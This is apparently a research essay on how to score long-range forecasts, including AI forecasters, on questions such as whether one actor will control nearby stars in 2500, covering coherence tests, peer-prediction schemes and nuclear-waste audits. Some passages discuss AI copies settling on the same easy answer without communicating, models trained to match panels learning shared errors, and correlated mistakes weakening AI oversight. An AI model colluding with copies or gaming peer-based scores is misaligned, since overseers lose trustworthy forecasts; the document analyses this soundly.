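|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady danger | 10% | 32% | 49% | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Danger passes | 10% | 12% | 14% | 0.14% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Danger returns | 10% | 12% | 40% | 0.14% | 0.01% | 0.19% |
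| Impossible | 10% | 8% | 15% | 0.14% | below zero | 0.04% |

Only the last row breaks a rule. The third is coherent, but it implies that the yearly danger will fall to less than a tenth of its present level and then rise about 17-fold after 2300. A forecaster might have a reason for this, such as wars between distant settlements, but people should ask for it. If there is no reason, the AI probably produced the three totals separately because each sounded plausible. Many human forecasters in Tetlock's study similarly failed to raise their probabilities enough for longer periods.

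We can also ask for the yearly hazard directly. Suppose the second forecaster, whose totals imply about 0.01% a year after 2100, gives 0.1% when asked about the year 2150 alone. The two yearly figures are so close that the trader's profit from the difference would be far below 0.01. But a hazard of 0.1% a year from 2100 to 2300 would bring the total by 2300 to 26%, instead of the 12% the forecaster gave. The trader could make 0.034 from that difference, so the forecasts clearly fail.

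It would take at least 16,000 question-years of scored outcomes to distinguish an annual probability of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. A reviewer can compound two such figures in an afternoon to check whether they disagree, but this won't show which is right.

### Predictable changes of mind

A rational forecaster's present probability for an event should also equal its expected future probability for the same event, which is why the possible rise and fall after the treaty question balanced out. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

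Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test of whether a forecaster uses all the information available. If it does, its latest revision should be uncorrelated with its earlier ones. Suppose forecasts of single control go from 10% to 13%, 16% and 19% in successive months, and the forecaster's revisions often follow this pattern. Anyone could guess that the next forecast will be about 22%, so the forecaster is taking in news too slowly.

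Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found that revisions were positively correlated with earlier ones in 50 of 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf's *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* covers about 1,200 revisions by economic forecasters between 1978 and 1982. An AI forecaster could produce that many in a month by updating its answers to 1,200 questions, but many of the revisions would be based on the same news and so would not be independent.

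Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecaster changes its mind with how much it learns. If its forecasts are p₀, p₁ and so on up to p_T, then

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (p_T − p_{T−1})²

uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)

A forecast's movement is the sum of its squared changes. For a rational forecaster, movement up to the point where the outcome is known equals initial uncertainty on average, though the two can differ in any one case. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who tosses two fair coins and forecasts the chance of two heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, it falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125.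 Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

Suppose an AI forecaster initially gives a 10% chance of single control in 2500. Its initial uncertainty is 0.09, which is the total movement we should expect before the question resolves. If its forecast alternates between 10% and 30%, each change adds 0.04, so after three changes it has moved more than we should expect over the full 474 years.

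Large movement in a single forecast is weak evidence of inconsistency, because a rational forecaster will sometimes move much more than average. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a forecaster starting from 10% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of squared changes) above 1.64. The forecast would have to move between 10% and 30% more than 40 times to exceed that. Averaging over many questions makes the test much more powerful.

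Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction in data on more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 world events. People who moved their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were about equal once the researchers removed very rapid price changes.

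### When steady revisions are rational

Both tests can mislead on questions about rare events. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year and gives humanity a 62.2% chance of avoiding one until 2500. Each year without a catastrophe leaves one less year of risk, so the forecast should rise by about 0.06 percentage points a year, reaching 62.8% after ten such years.

A steady rise like this is rational, even though it looks like the slow reaction that Nordhaus found. The forecaster sees a 99.9% chance of a tiny rise and a 0.1% chance of a fall to zero, so the expected change is zero. Until a catastrophe happens, the record contains only the rises. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single sequence of small movements can never prove a forecaster irrational, and that their averaging test can wrongly reject rational forecasters when the movements are very small.

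Tests of how an AI revises its forecasts are most useful on questions where ordinary news should change the forecast noticeably. For example, whether governments will sign a treaty is a better test question than whether humanity will survive until 2500.

If developers release a new version of the model between two forecasts, the forecast could change because of the new model rather than new evidence. Testers can avoid this by keeping one model and giving it old news in date order, for example from a monthly archive like the one Chandak and colleagues used.

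### How language models revise

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models' changes of mind are predictable as they reason. They had another model read the reasoning and estimate the probability it expressed at each stage. They then fitted

change in forecast = M × earlier forecast + constant

For a rational forecaster, M is zero on average. A positive M means that high forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model's revisions reinforce its initial forecasts.

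M was positive in 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning. The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three instructions and three kinds of question. The models received no new outside evidence while they reasoned. On forecasting questions, M averaged 0.037. At that rate, the gap between forecasts of 80% and 20% would widen by about 2 percentage points with each step of reasoning. Setups with values of M further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores.

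Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite in newer models. They had five frontier models choose chemistry and biology experiments and learn from the results. M was negative and movement exceeded uncertainty reduction, so the models overreacted to new data. Their beliefs changed most after the first batch of results.

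Akke and colleagues had to correct both tests for measurement noise. Suppose a forecaster's probability stays at 50%, but a tester's first reading is mistakenly 60% and the second is 50%. The probability seems to have changed in the direction that makes M negative. Without a correction, noise can make a rational forecaster appear to overreact.

Models can also react too little to new information. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave small open models 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news items. The models often changed their forecasts in the right direction, but by much less than human forecasters on Metaculus.

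These results may conflict less than they seem to. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Akke and colleagues' models also had weak evidence, a few noisy results from a huge number of possible experiments. Almost any news this year is weak evidence about who will control the stars in 2500, so overreaction may be the bigger danger in such forecasts, although no one has tested this.

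### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock price will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but perfectly coherent. A forecaster certain that one authority will control every star system within 100 light years in 2500 would also pass.

The checks also can't settle a disagreement between two coherent forecasters. Forecasters A and B held opposite views about the effect of a space treaty, yet both sets of forecasts satisfied the law of total probability.

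Some checks are easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because it gives a 50% chance that two events both happen when its other answers imply 25%. It would also give a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2100, by 2300 and by 2500, which implies that all danger ends in 2100. Using many kinds of checks together makes them harder to pass without a sensible picture of the future, though that picture can still be false.

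Passing these checks is weaker evidence of accuracy if a model was trained on them. The correlation between consistency and accuracy comes from models that nobody had trained to be consistent, and it may disappear once developers reward consistency directly. GPT-4o-mini's adjusted forecasts were more consistent than its original ones but not more accurate.

Developers still have good reasons to train for consistency, since contradictory forecasts are hard to use. Andrews and Sarkar suggest their measure as a possible training reward. Testers could keep some checks secret, such as comparisons of hazard rates. Paleka and colleagues suggest having another AI search for questions on which the forecaster is likely to contradict itself.

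A failed check is still informative, however the developers trained the model. The true probabilities are coherent, so an incoherent set of forecasts must differ from them somewhere. If a forecaster gives 62% to control and 55% to no control, at least one of those forecasts is wrong by 8.5 percentage points or more, whatever the true probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives the same kind of minimum error for a larger set. Mistral Small 3.2's average of 0.199 means that, in a typical set of 14 forecasts, at least one was wrong by roughly 20 points.

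This minimum holds at any horizon, so it is one of the few things anyone can prove today about the error in a forecast for 2500. But it doesn't show that a coherent forecaster is more accurate. If the true chance of single control were 60%, the forecaster that gave 62% and 55% would be much closer than one that gave 5% and 95%.

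## Scoring forecasters against one another

Two coherent forecasters can disagree completely about the year 2500, and we can't use consistency checks to tell which is right. Another way to score forecasters today is to compare them with one another. Economists and computer scientists have designed several such scores for questions that never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy prevented. They mainly want to reward people for thinking hard and reporting what they believe.

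Paying forecasters for giving the same answer can discourage them from reporting what they believe. If most forecasters think it unlikely that a single actor will control the nearby stars, someone with good reasons to disagree would earn more by giving the majority's answer.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer earns

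ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions (the geometric mean). An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

This rewards honesty because people's own opinions are a clue to what others think. Suppose an organiser asks a large group whether single control in 2500 is more likely than not. Everyone starts out believing that either 70% or 30% of the group thinks yes, with equal chances. Someone who thinks yes takes that as evidence for the 70% group and expects 58% of people to say yes (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Someone who thinks no expects 42%. If everyone else is honest, the scores are:

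| Answer | If 70% think yes | If 30% think yes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.28 | −0.43 |
| No | −0.43 | +0.28 |

Someone who thinks yes gives the first column a 70% chance, so they expect to score 0.07 by saying yes and −0.22 by saying no. The argument requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same opinion. The organiser doesn't need to know those starting beliefs.

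*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. Claiming to recognise these led to heavy penalties, and people answered more truthfully when their pay depended on the score.

Those people knew whether they recognised a name, but nobody knows who will control the stars in 2500. If 70% of a group honestly believed a bad argument for single control, they would still earn 0.28 each.

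### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, score each person's report by how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose two forecasters read a new study of spacecraft engines, and each reports whether it makes single control more likely or less likely. The organiser knows from past studies that one forecaster thinks "more" 80% of the time when the other thinks "more", and 30% of the time when the other thinks "less".

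A forecaster who reports "more" is scored as if they had forecast an 80% chance that the other forecaster will report "more", and one who reports "less" is scored as if they had forecast a 30% chance of that. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes "more" expects 0.16 for saying so and 0.41 for reporting "less", if the other forecaster is honest.

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But there are other equilibria. If both forecasters always report "more" without reading anything, they each score 0.04, which is higher than their scores would be if they were honest.

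Later versions of peer prediction use several questions so that forecasters aren't rewarded for giving the same answer to everything. In the version that Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) tested in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, two forecasters gain when they agree on the same question and lose when their answers to different questions match. If they give the same answer to everything, their gains and losses cancel out.

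Despite the title, the experiment lasted only a week. In it, 891 online workers forecast 18 events in sport, politics, economics and entertainment. Daily payments based on peer prediction led them to update their forecasts more often, but didn't make them noticeably more accurate. The average Brier score was 0.280 with peer prediction and 0.275 with ordinary scoring. Both are worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, so the typical worker may have had little knowledge for any scoring method to bring out.

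### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method for forecasters with good track records. The organiser divides them into two teams that can't communicate, then pays each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The penalty is the square of the distance in percentage points, so if that median is 12%, a forecaster who said 15% has a penalty of 9 and one who said 40% has a penalty of 784.

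Forecasters have to guess the median in advance. If they expect the other team to research the question carefully and answer honestly, their best strategy is usually to do the same.

Forecasters could also settle on an easier answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and any of these wins if they all choose it. But if Bob and Charlie know Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too. This assumes they expect everyone who does the work to reach the same answer.

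Reciprocal scoring can also penalize people for knowing more than others. A forecaster who finds a good argument that the other team has missed will lose money by using it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the argument, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, but if each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 60%. A good forecast for 2500 may well depend on arguments that few people have thought of.

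### A comparison with ordinary scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first could win $100 for accuracy, the second could win $100 for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a $100 lottery unrelated to their forecasts. The 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

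The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, compared with the lottery group's average. Lower is better. (The lottery group's own median is below zero because a few very inaccurate people raised its average.)

| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
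| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on people's best guesses (p = 0.40) and slightly worse on their full ranges (p = 0.03). Both methods did clearly better than the lottery. Because each group's standard error was about 0.05, a real difference of 0.1 in the best guesses would also fit the data.

This is good evidence that trying to match an expert panel can motivate people just as well as trying to match reality. But the panel was more accurate than the people trying to match it, and the questions resolved within four weeks, whereas nobody knows whether any panel is accurate about the year 2500.

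In a second study, two teams of forecasters agreed closely on how policies compared but underestimated total deaths. In summer 2020, the teams, of about a dozen top forecasters, estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. They never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in a very similar order (a rank correlation of 0.83). Their pooled forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and there were almost 317,000 by the end of September.

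If both teams' medians were close to the pooled figure, a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 for 2020 would have earned less than one who predicted 280,000.

Most forecasters seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated that the difference was typically about 15%.

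### The 2022 tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argued for using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried this later that year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts. The organisers wanted to find out whether these skills are early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster.

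The people who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Superforecasters generally gave lower estimates than experts, and they may have had more practice at predicting what people in tournaments say, so this pattern does not establish that the risks are low. Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no relationship with people's views on long-term risk. The two possible signs of a good long-range forecaster therefore do not support the same view, and it will take decades to learn whether either sign is useful.

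### Markets without an outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a late forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the organiser ends the market with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else gets

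r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

where q₀ is the previous forecast, q is their own and r is the final one. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 60% earns 0.061 if the market ends at 70%, and someone who moves it to 40% loses 0.102. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so a group can't profit by agreeing to give the same number every time.

A forecaster could still try to mislead later forecasters. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 50%, and a forecaster whose honest forecast is 49% reports 99%, as if they had seen strong evidence. If the next forecaster has only weak evidence, believes the report and turns out to be the last, the market ends near 99%. The liar earns about 0.64, but would have earned almost nothing by reporting honestly.

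For this reason, the method scores people only against someone who arrives much later, after others have added enough evidence to outweigh a lie. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium makes five assumptions:

- Everyone is rational, cares only about their average payment, and knows that the others do too.
- Everyone has the same beliefs before seeing their own evidence.
- Different evidence leads to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones saw.
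- Once the outcome is fixed, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is overwhelming.

The number of later forecasters the method needs depends on how good their evidence is. Suppose each sees one clue that points to the right answer a certain percentage of the time. The table shows how many clues, by a formula from the paper, are enough to guarantee that nobody expects the final forecast to differ from their own belief by more than one percentage point, even if they lie.

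| How often each clue is right | Later forecasters needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 21 |
| 60% | 149 |
| 55% | 461 |

These numbers are enough in every case, so fewer might be enough in practice. But evidence about who will control the stars in 2500 is probably closer to the bottom row than the top, and it would be hard to find hundreds of people with independent evidence.

The assumption that forecasters start with the same beliefs is also a problem, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for four months and still disagreed about AI.

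*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) says "self-resolving prediction market" is a misnomer, because the method is closer to peer prediction with people answering in turn. It is more doubtful about ordinary markets that pay out at their own final price, which it compares to a bubble with no underlying value. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications took too long. Its prices had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid according to real outcomes, so this doesn't show that a market can work without real outcomes.

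Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their method on people, and say that testing it is the most important next step.

### When the forecasters are AI systems

Two copies of an AI model usually agree because they are the same model. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question to GPT-OSS-120B, for example, it nearly always gave the same answer. A copy scored against another copy would therefore get a very high score whatever it predicted for the year 2500.

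Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, so that friends on opposite teams can't cheat. Anonymity wouldn't stop copies of one AI model from settling on the same easy answer, because they can do so without communicating. Karger and colleagues also assume, in their mathematical model of reciprocal scoring, that forecasters care at least a little about the truth, apart from the prize. If developers trained an AI only to match other forecasts, the training would reward a false answer as much as a true one, provided the models could agree on it.

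Using different models helps only to a limited extent because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes were similar to their own.

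Those results come mostly from questions with known answers, but models can also make the same errors when forecasting. In Lee and colleagues' Freeciv test, all the models overestimated the probability of rare events.

Suppose the median forecast from a panel of such models is 20% for an event with a true probability of 2%. The table shows how two forecasters would score.

| Forecast | Penalty for missing the panel | Penalty for missing the truth |
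|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0324 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.0324 |

Scoring against the panel exactly reverses the ranking. If developers used this score in training, they would teach an accurate model to make the panel's mistake.

Adding more models won't fix an error they all share. If each pair of forecasters has errors with a correlation of c, then averaging n of them reduces the random part of the error as much as averaging

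n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 models are worth about two independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about nine.

### Finding a more independent panel

One remedy is to give the models different evidence, such as documents about spacecraft engines for one and the history of empires for another. If neither had seen the other's documents, their agreement would be stronger evidence for the forecast. But they would still interpret the documents using what they learned in training, and most large models learn from much of the same text.

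Developers could also train models on different text. A vintage model such as talkie should not have picked up opinions about space from the modern internet, but it is too weak to judge a modern forecaster well, and old books have their own biases. Models trained mainly on different languages might be a better compromise, if developers can make them similarly capable.

Human panels avoid the problem of identical copies, but they can share errors with AI systems, which learn from what people write. For example, top human and AI forecasters both underestimated AI's chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026.

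The wording of a question can also push a whole panel in the same direction. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in the tournament's report, in which people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they gave odds instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters may be less sensitive to the answer format, but two panels that answered in percentages could agree closely on estimates that are far too high.

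Organisers can estimate how much error a panel shares by including questions with known probabilities, such as those from replays of simulated worlds. If the members all make the same mistakes on these questions, their agreement about the year 2500 should count for less. This method only reveals the kinds of mistakes that the test questions bring out, so a panel could be well calibrated about Freeciv and still share a misconception about how governments would work across light years.

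### Which panel to match

Under the right assumptions, these methods reward honesty and effort. They reward accuracy only if the people or models in the reference group are accurate, so someone has to choose that group. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. A forecaster who said 1% would score very well if the superforecasters were the reference group and worse if the experts were.

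Karger and colleagues describe a variant that doesn't require choosing between opposing views. Researchers studying forecasts about China identified four schools of thought and argued that the best forecasters could predict what each school would say. An AI forecaster could take a similar test about the year 2500 by predicting the answers of people who think a space treaty would prevent control by a single actor and of people who think it would encourage it. A high score would show that the AI understands both positions, but not which one is right.

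## Checking the reasoning when the outcome cannot be seen

Agreement among forecasters doesn't show that they are right, but an auditor can examine their reasoning. Nuclear waste regulators have done this for decades. Some waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, so people who want to bury it must first forecast how much will leak long after they die.

### A safety limit for the next million years

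The best-known US rules are for a proposed repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the safety standard, and the Department of Energy must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the repository would meet it.

EPA's 2001 standard for Yucca Mountain limited radiation doses for only 10,000 years. The National Academy of Sciences had advised a limit at the time of peak risk, and in July 2004 a federal court ruled that the 10,000-year cutoff was inconsistent with that advice, according to EPA. In 2008 EPA added a limit for the period up to a million years. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* calls this the federal government's first attempt to regulate public health so far into the future.

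The current rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001). For 10,000 years, a hypothetical person living nearby may receive at most 150 microsieverts a year from the repository. After that the limit rises to 1,000 microsieverts, about a third of what a typical American gets from natural sources.

The Department of Energy has to forecast these doses with a performance assessment. The department lists the events and processes that could affect the repository, such as earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and a wetter climate, and estimates the probability of each. It then estimates the resulting doses and weights them by those probabilities. The commission compares the mean dose with the limit.

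The mean dose can be low even when there is a small chance of a large dose. If there is a 99% chance of no dose and a 1% chance of 10,000 microsieverts a year, the mean is 100 microsieverts a year, which meets the stricter limit. The department can also ignore any event with less than a 1 in 100 million chance per year. Such an event has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening within 10,000 years, but the cutoff applies to the full million years, over which the chance could be almost 1%.

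The department has to show a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, judged on the full record. It doesn't have to prove that the repository will be safe, because the rules acknowledge that proof is impossible over such periods. It can't leave out an important quantity just because measuring it is hard, and it should consider the full range of reasonable values, not only the extremes.

### Evidence from two billion years ago

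Regulators can't wait long enough to see whether nuclear waste escapes, but geologists can study natural analogues, which are places where something similar has already happened. The most famous is at Oklo in Gabon, where scientists discovered in 1972 that uranium ore had worked as a nuclear reactor about two billion years earlier. It ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years and produced many of the same substances as a nuclear power station. The plutonium moved only a few metres before it decayed, though some other products, including gases, escaped.

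Oklo shows that rock can hold some kinds of waste for far longer than a million years, but not how often this happens, because we are more likely to find an ancient reactor if its contents stayed in place. The chemistry at Oklo also differs from that at Yucca Mountain, where the waste would sit above the water table and oxygen could reach it. A uranium deposit in similar volcanic rock at Peña Blanca in Mexico is a closer match.

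An auditor could look for analogues of some parts of a forecast about space. Particle accelerators and old spacecraft provide evidence about how radiation damages equipment over time. Old empires are a much weaker analogue of an interstellar authority, since none governed places so distant that exchanging a message took decades.

### Holding people constant

The Yucca Mountain rules require the Department of Energy to consider how the geology, groundwater and climate could change over a million years. But it must assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology will remain as they are at the time of its licence application.

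The person who receives the dose therefore eats like an average resident of Amargosa Valley, a nearby town, and drinks two litres of local well water a day. The rules also describe the one accident that future people are assumed to cause. Someone looking for water drills through a corroded waste container, using present-day methods, and doesn't seal the hole properly. The department must work out the earliest date when drillers could do this without noticing.

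EPA took a similar approach to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in New Mexico. It wanted to limit the effect of "inherently conjectural" assumptions about the future.

This makes the forecast easier to audit by changing the question. The department has to show that the repository would be safe for people who live as we do, rather than predict how people will live in the year 500,000. That is reasonable for a safety decision, but it won't help with the year-2500 question. If we held today's technology and institutions constant, no one would control any other star system, so the answer would always be no.

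### Sixteen experts on the next 10,000 years

Before the EPA fixed these assumptions for WIPP, the Department of Energy tried to forecast what people would do there. The repository holds waste from nuclear weapons work in a layer of salt 655 metres underground. The salt should contain the waste if left alone, so the main danger is that people will forget the waste is there and drill into it.

*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how four teams, made up of 16 physical, social and political scientists and other experts, estimated the probability of such intrusion. The experts toured the site, were trained in estimating probabilities, and each spent about two weeks on the problem over the next two months. They then returned to give probabilities for different futures and for intrusion in each.

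The teams imagined futures in which technology advanced, collapsed or collapsed and recovered, and one in which part of the south-western United States joined northern Mexico in a new country. They mostly agreed that the US government was unlikely to control the site for 10,000 years. They disagreed much more about the probability of intrusion:

| Team | Activity | Chance of intrusion within 10,000 years |
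|---|---|---|
| Washington B | Drilling for oil and gas | 1.0% |
| Boston | Drilling for oil and gas | 3.7% |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 6.9% |
| Washington A | Resource exploration and extraction | 20.2% |

The activities aren't identical, which explains some of the spread, but people on the same team also disagreed about the same activity. Estimates from three members of the Boston team implied chances of 1%, 29% and 82% that wells for injecting waste fluids would reach the repository. Hora and colleagues had less confidence in these estimates than in the team's other estimates, partly because the experts had sent them by letter without explanation.

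Because the teams wrote down most of their steps, we can still find mistakes. The Washington B team thought that drilling above the repository would happen only if the government lost effective control, which it gave a 20% chance of happening in the first 200 years. It put the chance of drilling in the wider area at 34%, so the chance of drilling at the site should be 0.34 × 0.2, or 6.8%. The report gives this figure, but then uses 27.2% to calculate the average number of boreholes. That is 0.34 × 0.8, so someone seems to have multiplied by the chance that the government would keep control.

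The same mistake affects the forecast for the next 300 years. The report's summary gives an average of 0.93 boreholes per square mile over the full period, but using 20% throughout gives about 0.26.

An auditor can also question forecasts that contain no obvious mistake. Three members of the Washington A team together gave a 23% chance of intrusion in the first 200 years and 17% in the next 9,800. The average yearly risk falls about 70-fold, even though they expected warnings and records to become useless in the later period. They may have thought people would have extracted everything worth drilling for by then. That is a sensible reason, but the forecast depends on it, so they should have stated it clearly and estimated how likely it was.

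A fourth member of that team thought intrusion was almost certain without guards or similar active controls, and he expected the chance of having such controls to fall to zero over 2,000 years. Yet his intuitive estimate of the chance of intrusion within 10,000 years was only 7%. This contradiction could be seen only because he was also asked about the steps separately.

### What happened to the experts' forecasts

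Two of the four teams raised the option of leaving the site unmarked, because warnings might attract people. The separate panel in *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* concluded that the site must be marked, with truthful messages in several forms, including pictures and scientific diagrams.

The Department of Energy later asked EPA to accept that guards, markers and records would prevent all intrusion for 700 years. EPA refused. According to the Department of Energy's *Expert Judgment* (2014), neither expert panel had seen the final design for the markers and records or estimated how long it would work. The department did not ask EPA to count the panels' results as evidence for the 700 years. It had shown its proposal to three reviewers, but EPA's rules for expert judgment require at least five experts.

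For the rate of drilling, EPA replaced judgment with a formula. The department counts the deep boreholes that people have drilled in the surrounding region, the Delaware Basin, over the past 100 years, and assumes that drilling will continue at that rate for 10,000 years. The Department of Energy's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024) tracks the result:

| Source of the rate | Boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years |
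|---|---|
| Maximum in EPA's 1985 guidance | 30 |
| The department's 1996 application | 46.8 |
| Formula in 2023 | 141.6 |

The drilling rate tripled in 27 years because of an oil boom, and the department expects it to keep rising for many years. The formula is easy to audit because anyone with the drilling records will get the same answer, but that doesn't make it a good forecast. Two of the expert teams expected drilling for resources to end within 300 to 500 years, which seems more plausible than 10,000 years of drilling at the recent rate. The formula is probably pessimistic, which is a safer error for a regulator.

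Assumptions about technology also went out of date. In 1996 the department reported that companies in the area rarely drilled horizontally because it cost too much. All 29 wells that companies completed near the site in the year to August 2023 had horizontal sections.

Regular reviews catch some of these changes. The department must apply for recertification about every five years, and its next application was due by 26 November 2026, according to EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification*. In a letter about planned changes to the site, EPA (2025) found a reasonable expectation of compliance even after making its own adjustments to the department's model. Auditors could similarly review an AI forecast about the year 2500 every few years.

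### What an auditor can check about the stars

The physical part of a forecast about cosmic allocation resembles the geological part of a waste assessment. Suppose an AI forecaster assumes that people will send 1,000-tonne ships at 20% of the speed of light, about the speed needed to reach 79 light years by 2500 after leaving in 2100. The energy of motion of each ship is

(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

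Here m is the ship's mass, v its speed and c the speed of light. At 20% of light speed γ is 1.0206, so each ship needs about 1.9 × 10²¹ joules, roughly three years of humanity's present energy use. The Sun gives off that much in about five millionths of a second.

If the forecaster moves the departure date to 2300, the ships need to travel at about 40% of light speed, and each needs more than four times as much energy. An engineer today can find the error in a forecast that changes the date without changing the energy. These figures are minimums, since real engines waste energy and the ships have to slow down at the other end.

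No equation can predict whether the first settlers will obey Earth, or whether their descendants will want the same things. An auditor can check whether assumptions about institutions and values are clear, consistent and compatible with history. But history includes both short-lived empires and long-lived religions, and the auditor can't calculate which an interstellar authority would resemble.

### How long an early arrangement lasts

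Much depends on how long an early settlement of who owns what would last. Suppose several powers agree to divide the nearby stars, and there is a constant yearly chance r that something undoes the agreement. The chance that it survives for t years is about

e^(−rt)

| Yearly chance of being undone | After 400 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 96% | 90% | 37% |
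| 0.1% | 67% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.005% | practically zero |

At 0.1% a year, someone who knew every detail of an agreement signed in 2100 would know a lot about 2500 but almost nothing about the year 12,100. As with small yearly risks of catastrophe, we can't tell from a forecaster's track record which row applies.

An arrangement can also come back after it ends. Suppose single control ends with a yearly chance a when it exists, and arises with a yearly chance b when it doesn't. The probability of single control after t years depends on whether it exists today, but the difference between the two cases shrinks as

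e^(−(a + b)t)

In both cases, the probability approaches b / (a + b).

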